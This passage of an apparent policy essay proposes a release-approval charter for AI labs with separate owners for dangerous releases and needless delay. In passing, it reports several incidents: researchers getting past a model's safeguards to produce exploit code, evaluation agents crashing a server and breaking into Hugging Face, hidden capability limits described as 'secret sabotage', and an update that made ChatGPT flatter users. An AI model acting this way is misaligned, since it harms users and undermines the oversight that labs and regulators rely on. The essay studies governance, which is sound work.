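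Tetlock and Mellers also describe forecasters who defend an exaggerated warning as the right mistake to make, arguing that underestimating an enemy does more harm. A danger owner can't use that defence if the lab records the probability of danger separately from how much harm it would do.

### What a lab can record

Near misses, in which something could have done serious harm but didn't, happen far more often than catastrophes. The number found depends on how hard people look, so a lab that counts each one against the danger owner gives that person a reason to stop looking. The lab would do better to ask whether either owner had predicted which safeguard would fail.

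The record should also include rollbacks, which can correct either error. OpenAI corrected a release when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. Anthropic removed a restriction a day after launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, dropping hidden limits on using the model for AI research that researchers and developers had called "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

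A later hold on Fable 5 shows what a fuller record could contain. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

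| What to record | The June hold |
|---|---|
| Days held | 14 before the government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, 19 for Fable 5 |
| What the extra days revealed | Less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit |
| What changed before the re-release | A new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| What that change cost | The filter flagged more harmless coding requests |
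| Who went without | Anthropic's cybersecurity partners and hundreds of millions of Fable 5 users |

On this record, the hold looks mostly needless. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the first day, said that other public models could do the same things, and later tests supported this. But Anthropic ran those tests and had a strong interest in the result. Government researchers also tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That comparison is the most useful evidence here, but it would be more useful if the researchers had published it themselves.

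The record is weakest on the people who went without the model. The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5* (2026) reports that roughly 200 firms have access to Mythos, while Anthropic writes of "a small number" of partners for Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), more than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". A former White House cyber official told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. A delay owner would have asked those companies how many flaws they had been finding each week with Mythos, and how many they found with other tools during the hold.

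The case also shows why a lab needs to define an incident beforehand. The government thought the Amazon finding was serious enough to take a model away from the public, while Anthropic thought it was minor. In the ten-launch example, a disagreement like that could by itself change which owner looked more accurate.

Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for grading a jailbreak, which is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. Both owners could agree to grade near misses this way. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, since much weaker models could produce the same code.

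### Checking a claim about the harm from delay

Some delays come at a worse time than others, and a count of days held doesn't reflect this. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that advanced AI gives cyber defenders an advantage that may last only briefly, until strong attacking abilities become widely available. OpenAI calls this period the defender's window. A two-week hold would use up a sixth of a 12-week window, but only about 4% of a year-long one.

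OpenAI sells models to defenders, so it gains if people believe this. In June it had objected that the government's limits on its GPT-5.6 model kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A chart in OpenAI's *Defense Factory* shows the window as a gap between rising curves, but its caption describes the curves as illustrative, not as measurements or forecasts.

A delay owner could turn the argument into an estimate that others can check. Suppose that 200 firms are waiting for a model, and that each would use it to fix three serious flaws a week that its current tools miss. A two-week hold then postpones 1,200 fixes. If attackers exploit one in a thousand of those flaws in the meantime, and each break-in costs $5 million, the expected loss is $6 million. Each number points to something the lab can measure later:

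- **The length of the window.** The lab can note when a freely downloadable model first matches the held one on a fixed set of attack tasks. Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in *The Defender’s Window*, in August, that such models were only a few months behind. He expected one due at the end of that month to make the threat significantly worse. A delay owner who made such a prediction would also need to name the test that would settle it.
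- **The flaws that defenders fix.** OpenAI has published five weeks of figures on the urgent and high-priority findings that its own teams closed. It warns that closing a finding doesn't prove that anyone independently verified the fix, so a lab should count only verified ones.
- **The break-ins during the wait.** The lab can compare firms that got the model early with similar firms that waited. In June, more than 100 US companies and agencies regained Mythos before everyone else, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. But the government selected them, so they may have been better defended to begin with. A lab with more qualified applicants than places could choose between them by lottery.

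If the firms turn out to fix one extra flaw a week instead of three, the estimate falls to $2 million, and the delay owner can use that result when assessing the next hold.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, observes that AI able to help deceive people has been widely available for years without completely changing how attackers work. Saxe uses this to argue for giving defenders wide access. But if attackers are slow to adopt new tools, the window is longer than OpenAI suggests, and a short hold does less harm.

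### Pay, reappointment and published dissents

Attaching a bonus to any of these measures would invite manipulation. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers delivered steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, which hurt the company as a whole. A danger owner who received a bonus for every year without an incident would object to almost everything. If the delay owner's bonus depended on short holds, that owner would have little interest in what the extra days revealed.

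Reappointment is a better incentive because the board can consider several years of work together. But both owners may drift towards the board's known opinions as reappointment approaches. Tetlock and Mellers suggest formally making up for the career damage people suffer for taking unpopular positions that prove right. A board could do this by counting an objection in an owner's favour if later evidence supported it, even if the decider had overruled it.

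Publishing each owner's dissents is easy and lets outsiders judge the owner, but it also commits owners to a public position, which leads people to defend it instead of reconsidering it. An owner who has written down what evidence would change their mind can admit an error more easily. The lab could also give dissents to the board immediately but publish them months later, after the owners have had a chance to add what they have learned.

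Even with no money at stake, each owner can become defensive. The danger owner may ask for one more test because nobody will blame them for it, and the delay owner may object to every hold so that nobody can accuse them of staying silent. Hall (2015) cites research suggesting that too much accountability can do as much damage as too little.

Critics also tend to alternate between blaming an organization for missing a danger and blaming it for a false alarm. They faulted US intelligence agencies for missing the September 11 attacks, and then for warning of weapons that Iraq didn't have. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong" and want political opponents to agree on measures of accuracy. If a lab reviews decisions only after an accident, its danger owner will face most of the reviews and its delay owner almost none.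 The lab could instead pick a few releases and a few holds at random each year, and show the reviewers only what the owners knew at the time.

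## What would a charter with two accountable owners say?

A charter for an approval body would make one person accountable for dangerous releases and another for needless delay, give them the same access and funding, and leave the decision to a third person. Both owners could appeal to the board, but neither could veto a major launch. Research supports some of the clauses much better than others, and no AI company appears to have tried them together.

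Each clause below is graded by the evidence for it. "Strong" means many experiments, or a careful comparison of real decisions, support the idea in another field. "Suggestive" means the support comes from smaller experiments, models or case histories. "Untested" means nobody seems to have tried the idea.

### The eleven clauses

> **1. Owners.** The board appoints two people by name. The danger owner answers for releases the lab should have held back, and the delay owner answers for releases it should not have held back. Each serves three years on a fixed salary. The board can remove either owner only by a two-thirds vote, and never for their advice.

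The evidence for having an owner accountable for dangerous releases is strong, because risk managers at a European bank cut defaults by more than half. Having an owner accountable for needless delay is untested. Companies can set up a risk committee without naming who owns each risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer 90% for its risk committee and 0% for naming risk owners. The rule for removing members comes from *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), which would require a special majority and a special reason, and would never let a company remove members over the substance of their decisions.

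> **2. Equal access and budgets.** Both owners can read the same documents and question any employee. The board sets equal budgets for them two years ahead.

Models of advocacy suggest that the side with more money can pull a decision its way. Setting each side's budget early stops the company from cutting it after unwelcome advice. Meta similarly pays several years of funding in advance into a trust for its Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts.

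> **3. One evidence file.** A non-voting secretary who reports to the board keeps one file. It contains every test, including abandoned ones, and every estimate of the losses a delay would cause.

The case for pooling facts is strong, because 65 studies together show that groups decide badly when the relevant facts are split among their members. The evidence for a neutral secretary is only suggestive and comes mainly from Leitax, the electronics company that put an independent group in charge of its forecasting. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can send information late or bury it in long documents, so the secretary should also write a two-page index and check important claims with the staff who did the work.

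> **4. Private estimates.** Before the meeting, each member gives the secretary estimates of the probability that the release is dangerous, the loss from approving a dangerous release and the loss from delaying a safe one, along with any facts other members may not know. The secretary reveals all the submissions at once.

The evidence is suggestive. Students in a forecasting experiment stayed close to the first number they saw, and members of drug advisory panels followed the votes cast before theirs.

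> **5. Agreed tests.** Before an important test, both owners and the decider sign a page stating what each result would change.

Scientists who agree on tests with their opponents also provide suggestive evidence. They seldom change their minds, but most think this work is better than their other research.

> **6. The decider.** One named person decides, giving reasons and estimates in writing. That person is not one of the two owners and does not run the product.

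There is some evidence, though not conclusive, that whoever decides on a release should not also argue for or against it. The evidence comes from models of advocacy and from a 2006 shuttle launch, where NASA's administrator both argued for flying and made the decision.

> **7. Burden of proof.** The product team has to prove more as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to undo.

| Possible harm | Who has to prove what |
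|---|---|
| Moderate, and the lab can undo it within days | The danger owner shows a specific reason to hold |
| Severe, but the lab can withdraw the model | The product team shows that the risk is below the threshold, where the expected losses from releasing and holding are equal |
| Catastrophic or impossible to undo | The product team shows, with evidence from outside the lab, that the risk is below a ceiling the board set beforehand |

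Engineers who doubted the Challenger launch had to prove danger with data that nobody had. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI has no such figure, so the lab's board has to choose one and defend it. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that safety cases suit mature technologies and can't rule out unknown risks. A product team that presents a safety case should therefore list the ways its product could cause harm that nobody has tested.

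> **8. Expiring holds.** A hold lasts 30 days at most. The decider can renew it by writing down what the lab will learn or fix in the extra time. If nobody renews it, the lab may release the model, except in the catastrophic band, where the board decides.

Expiring holds are untested at AI labs. Deadlines made US drug reviews faster, but drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems. Anyone with a specific reason should therefore be able to renew a hold easily.

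> **9. Appeal.** Either owner can appeal to the board's safety committee, which rules within five working days. Three members are enough for a ruling. The release is on hold during the appeal, whichever decision is being appealed.

The evidence is suggestive. The campaign group Not For Private Gain reports court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, without pushback. The committee's requests for more data delayed other models. But the public doesn't know when or why these delays happened. The group also found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. The secretary should work for the committee as well, and brief it between launches. Anthropic has required regular briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust since April 2026.

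> **10. Dissents.** An owner who disagrees with a decision writes a one-page dissent before the outcome is known. The board gets it the same day, and the lab publishes it six months later without details that would help attackers.

This is suggestive, based on the two NASA officials who wrote their objections on a flight certificate in 2006.

> **11. Review.** Every major decision has a review date within six months. The reviewers judge the decision from the file alone before they learn what happened. They also review a few small releases and short holds that the secretary picks at random.

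The evidence for judging reasons as well as results is suggestive and comes from a forecasting tournament. Random reviews are untested. OpenAI already decides at least every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models. That check covers whether the risk is still acceptable, but not whether the original decision was a good one. A lab could review both at the same time.

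### One launch under the charter

Suppose a lab has trained a model called Heron that is very good at finding software flaws. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the lab's testers report that Heron can break into moderately well-protected systems, and the secretary opens a file. The harm would be severe, but the lab could stop it by withdrawing the model, which runs on the lab's own computers. The product team therefore has to show that the risk is below the threshold.

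On March 3, the members submit private estimates of the chance that attackers could get around the safeguards and use Heron for a major attack. The danger owner puts it at 6% and the delay owner at 0.8%. They agree that publicly releasing a dangerous model would do $2 billion of damage, and that holding a safe one for 30 days would cost $20 million, mostly because companies would fix their own flaws later. Given those losses, holding the model is better if the chance is above about 1%.

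The next day, the owners and the decider sign a test agreement under which an outside team will attack the safeguards from March 8 to 12. In earlier trials, the team broke 80% of unsafe systems and 5% of sound ones. This time it fails to break the safeguards, which lowers the danger owner's estimate to 1.3% and the delay owner's to about 0.2%. They still disagree, because only the danger owner's estimate is above the threshold.

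At the meeting on March 17, the danger owner asks for a hold and the delay owner for a public release. The decider, whose own estimate is 0.7%, asks about a third choice, which is to give Heron to 200 security firms for 30 days and monitor them closely. The members estimate that this would limit the damage from a dangerous model to $100 million. If the model is safe, making everyone else wait would cost $8 million. The table shows each choice's expected loss in millions of dollars.

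| Choice | Danger owner (1.3%) | Delay owner (0.2%) | Decider (0.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 26.5 | 3.4 | 14.0 |
| Hold for 30 days | 19.7 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Release to 200 firms | 9.2 | 8.2 | 8.6 |

Releasing to everyone is the best choice if the delay owner is right and the worst if the danger owner is right. The limited release costs roughly the same either way, and the decider chooses it. The delay owner does not appeal but writes a dissent, saying that a public release would be better at any risk below about 0.42% and that the caution will cost around $5 million.

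Vetted security firms' use of Heron won't show much about what criminals could do with it. At the danger owner's request, the lab therefore pays a second group of outsiders to attack the safeguards throughout the 30 days. The owners agree that this group would break 75% of unsafe systems and 5% of sound ones. The limited release begins on March 22, and the hold on public access expires on April 21.

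The second group fails too. If the two groups' mistakes are independent, the danger owner's estimate falls to about 0.35%, so both owners would now release Heron to everyone. But on April 19, a thief breaks into one firm's account. Monitoring locks it before the thief gets anything useful. The danger owner asks for another 30 days. The decider grants 14 because engineers say they need that long to add a second login step. The delay owner dissents again, arguing that the lab could add the step after release. The lab releases Heron to the public on May 5.

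The review takes place on September 15. No major attack has occurred, as both owners had thought likely, so the reviewers look at smaller predictions. The danger owner had predicted a 60% chance that someone would publish a way around the safeguards within 90 days of the public release, and the delay owner had predicted 25%. Someone did on July 14, the 70th day. The delay owner had predicted that the first 200 firms would fix 600 flaws that their other tools had missed, and the danger owner had predicted 150. The secretary verified 480 fixes.

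The reviewers approve of the limited release but of only part of the extension. The engineers finished the login step in six days, but nobody told the decider, so the hold continued for another eight days and achieved nothing. The board adds a sentence to clause 8 saying that a hold ends as soon as the named work is done, and asks the delay owner to track that work in future.

### Updates, new models and internal use

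The charter needs three versions because Heron's process would be far too slow for a product that changes every week and would start too late for a model that staff use before the public does.

| | Routine update | New frontier model | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | A manager from another product | The chief executive or a named deputy | An executive outside research |
| Who has to make the case | Whoever wants a hold | The product team | The research team |
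| Longest hold without renewal | 3 days | 30 days | 7 days |
| Danger owner's power | Veto | Appeal, which suspends the release | Immediate stop for up to 72 hours |
| Review | A random sample every quarter | Every decision, within six months | Monthly while staff use the model |

The danger owner has the final say on updates, as the bank's risk managers did on riskier loans. OpenAI already allows lighter tests when it releases an updated model. But an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, so either owner should be able to move an update into the full process.

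Internal use needs the fastest stopping procedure. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in October that risks were emerging earlier, during development itself (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is an example. Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to an evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. A danger owner who could stop the evaluation for 72 hours without having to persuade anyone first would have had two clear occasions to do so.

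A minimum waiting period would also protect against haste. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a fingerprint of the exact version of a model with an auditor. For a fixed period afterwards, initially 10 days and perhaps eventually 90, staff could use that version only for safety tests. In an emergency, such as an attack by another model, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, but only to respond to that emergency, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the permission.

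The main advantage of a fixed wait is that it is hard to argue away under pressure. It also guarantees some needless delay, because a safe model has to wait ten days even if the tests finish in four. The proposal limits this delay by applying the wait only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete it, and by letting training continue. Ten days seems reasonable for models like that. At 90 days the wait would need its own delay owner, because researchers would spend three months working with an older model.

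### A veto or an appeal for the danger owner

The Challenger disaster is one argument for a veto on major launches, because engineers could advise against that launch but couldn't stop it. A veto also worked at the bank. Without a veto, a danger owner has to persuade the chief executive and may give up on a worry that is real but hard to prove.

But a veto also changes who gets the job. A company that has to give someone the power to stop its most valuable product will look for someone unlikely to use it. The choice is then between an agreeable person with a veto and a more independent one who has to persuade others.

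Suppose the independent person would notice 80% of dangerous releases and persuade the decider or the board to stop 70% of those, preventing 56% overall. The agreeable person, who has a veto, would need to notice at least 56% to do as well, and someone chosen for being easy to work with might not. The comparison depends on how often the decider or the board listens. If the independent person persuaded them only 30% of the time, that would prevent 24% of dangerous releases, and even a fairly inattentive colleague with a veto would do better.

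The charter weakens this effect by having the board appoint the owners, but chief executives usually have a lot of influence over their boards. An appeal that suspends the launch is a reasonable compromise. It blocks the model's release for up to five working days and gives the danger owner a hearing before people who didn't set the launch date. A lab whose board never upholds an appeal should reconsider the veto.

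### Who should answer for delay

If the head of product were the delay owner, they would mainly notice how a delay harms the company, not how it harms the public. They are otherwise the obvious candidate, since they know the customers, have the sales figures and already dislike delays.

Suppose a new, cheap model would take sales from the company's expensive one. Delaying it by a month might earn the company $2 million and cost the public $15 million, and the head of product would have little reason to object. Delaying a flagship model by a month might cost the company $40 million but the public only $5 million, because rivals sell something similar. The head of product would then fight hard against a delay that hardly matters to anyone else.

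A public-benefit advocate, perhaps someone who has run a hospital's computer systems, would focus on the right loss but would lack the data and possibly the standing. The choice of person can also provoke opposition. Schuett and colleagues report that Google shut down an outside AI ethics council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members.

It is probably better to appoint the advocate as delay owner and let the head of product apply for the release and present the business case. Clause 2 then gives the advocate a right to the product data. A small company may have to give both jobs to the head of product, but it should at least require separate figures for the company's loss and the public's. Neither arrangement has been tested.

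### One decider or a panel

A panel should make fewer mistakes than one person. If three people are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. But the members of a real panel all read the same file, so the gain would be smaller.

Voting rules can also cause delay that nobody chose. Schuett and colleagues point out that requiring a high quorum or a large majority can bias a board towards inaction. Suppose a panel of five needs four votes to release a model. If one member is on holiday, a single refusal among the other four blocks the release.

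A single decider is faster and, because no one else shares the blame, easier to hold accountable. For launches that risk catastrophic or irreversible harm, though, one person's mistake could do too much damage, so a lab could use a panel of three. Each member would write an estimate, and release would need two votes. The chief executive could sit on the panel but would not choose the other members.

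### Objections to having two owners

The best argument for appointing only a danger owner is that commercial leaders already argue for speed. The 2023 proposals for AI ethics boards took roughly this view. Schuett and colleagues considered six jobs for such a board, from overseeing releases to protecting whistleblowers. All six were ways of reducing risk, and none involved noticing needless caution.

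A lab that can afford only one owner should start with the danger owner, since the evidence for that role is much better. But a delay owner can weaken an exaggerated case for speed as well as strengthen a good one. In the Heron case, the head of product could have said that the delay was costing a fortune. The delay owner had to estimate the loss at $20 million and predict that 600 flaws would be repaired, and the reviewers found 480. If most of the loss came from those flaws, the estimate for the next launch should be nearer $16 million.

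**Equal advocates create false balance.** Two equally polished presentations could make a question look open even when the evidence overwhelmingly favors one side. In experiments, referees who heard two opposing parties were more inclined to divide the disputed amount equally, which gives some reason to worry. A tendency to split the difference could be disastrous when the possible harm is catastrophic.

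Splitting the difference between the owners' recommendations is more dangerous than averaging their probabilities. If they estimate 20% and 0.2%, the average is about 10%, which is ten times Heron's threshold and would still mean a hold. But if one owner wants a hold and the other wants a full release, a limited release feels fair to both, even though some models are too dangerous for even 200 customers. The charter gives the owners equal access but doesn't give their conclusions equal weight. The decider should approve a limited release only if it has the lowest expected loss and, in the catastrophic band, meets the board's ceiling without counting the delay owner's estimate of the benefits.

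**Assigned roles harden positions.** A person who argues for caution at every meeting for three years may stop noticing evidence against it, and their colleagues may stop listening. In one experiment, groups whose members each had to argue for one option exchanged more facts but made no better decisions.

The charter partly guards against owners who object automatically. It lets them say they have no case, commits them in advance to what would change their estimates, and gives the decision to someone else. The board can also appoint people who already care about the error they will answer for, because sincere dissenters do better than people playing a part. It is unknown whether these measures are enough over three years. A board could check by counting how often each owner has declined to object. An owner who has objected every time in a dozen launches is probably no longer giving the decider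 useful information.

Making one owner accountable for dangerous releases might also make other people careless about the danger. Schuett and colleagues thought ethics boards would have this effect and suggested that companies make clear what each team is still expected to do. The product team should therefore sign its own risk assessment before that owner sees it.

**Competition can lead a lab to ignore any charter.** In 2022 Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its AI ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which effectively ended it. A contract can make an outside board's decisions legally binding, but Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach of contract. A lab that expected to lose its lead to a rival might accept that liability.

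A charter can't prevent this without help from outsiders. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's SB 53 lets AI companies design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. A lab that put its charter into the risk-management framework it publishes under SB 53 could face penalties for ignoring the charter, and its rivals would be under comparable rules.

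That gives labs a new reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain calls the framework OpenAI wrote for these laws a watered-down version of its older one. The California law deals with catastrophic risk, so the state would have no particular reason to check how a lab treats needless delay. Legal backing is therefore likely to strengthen the danger owner before the delay owner.

When a rival releases a similar model, the public loses less from a hold, but the company loses more. A chief executive who sees only the company's loss will want to launch sooner, even though waiting has become less harmful to everyone else. If the file includes estimates of both losses, the decider has to write down which one justified the launch.
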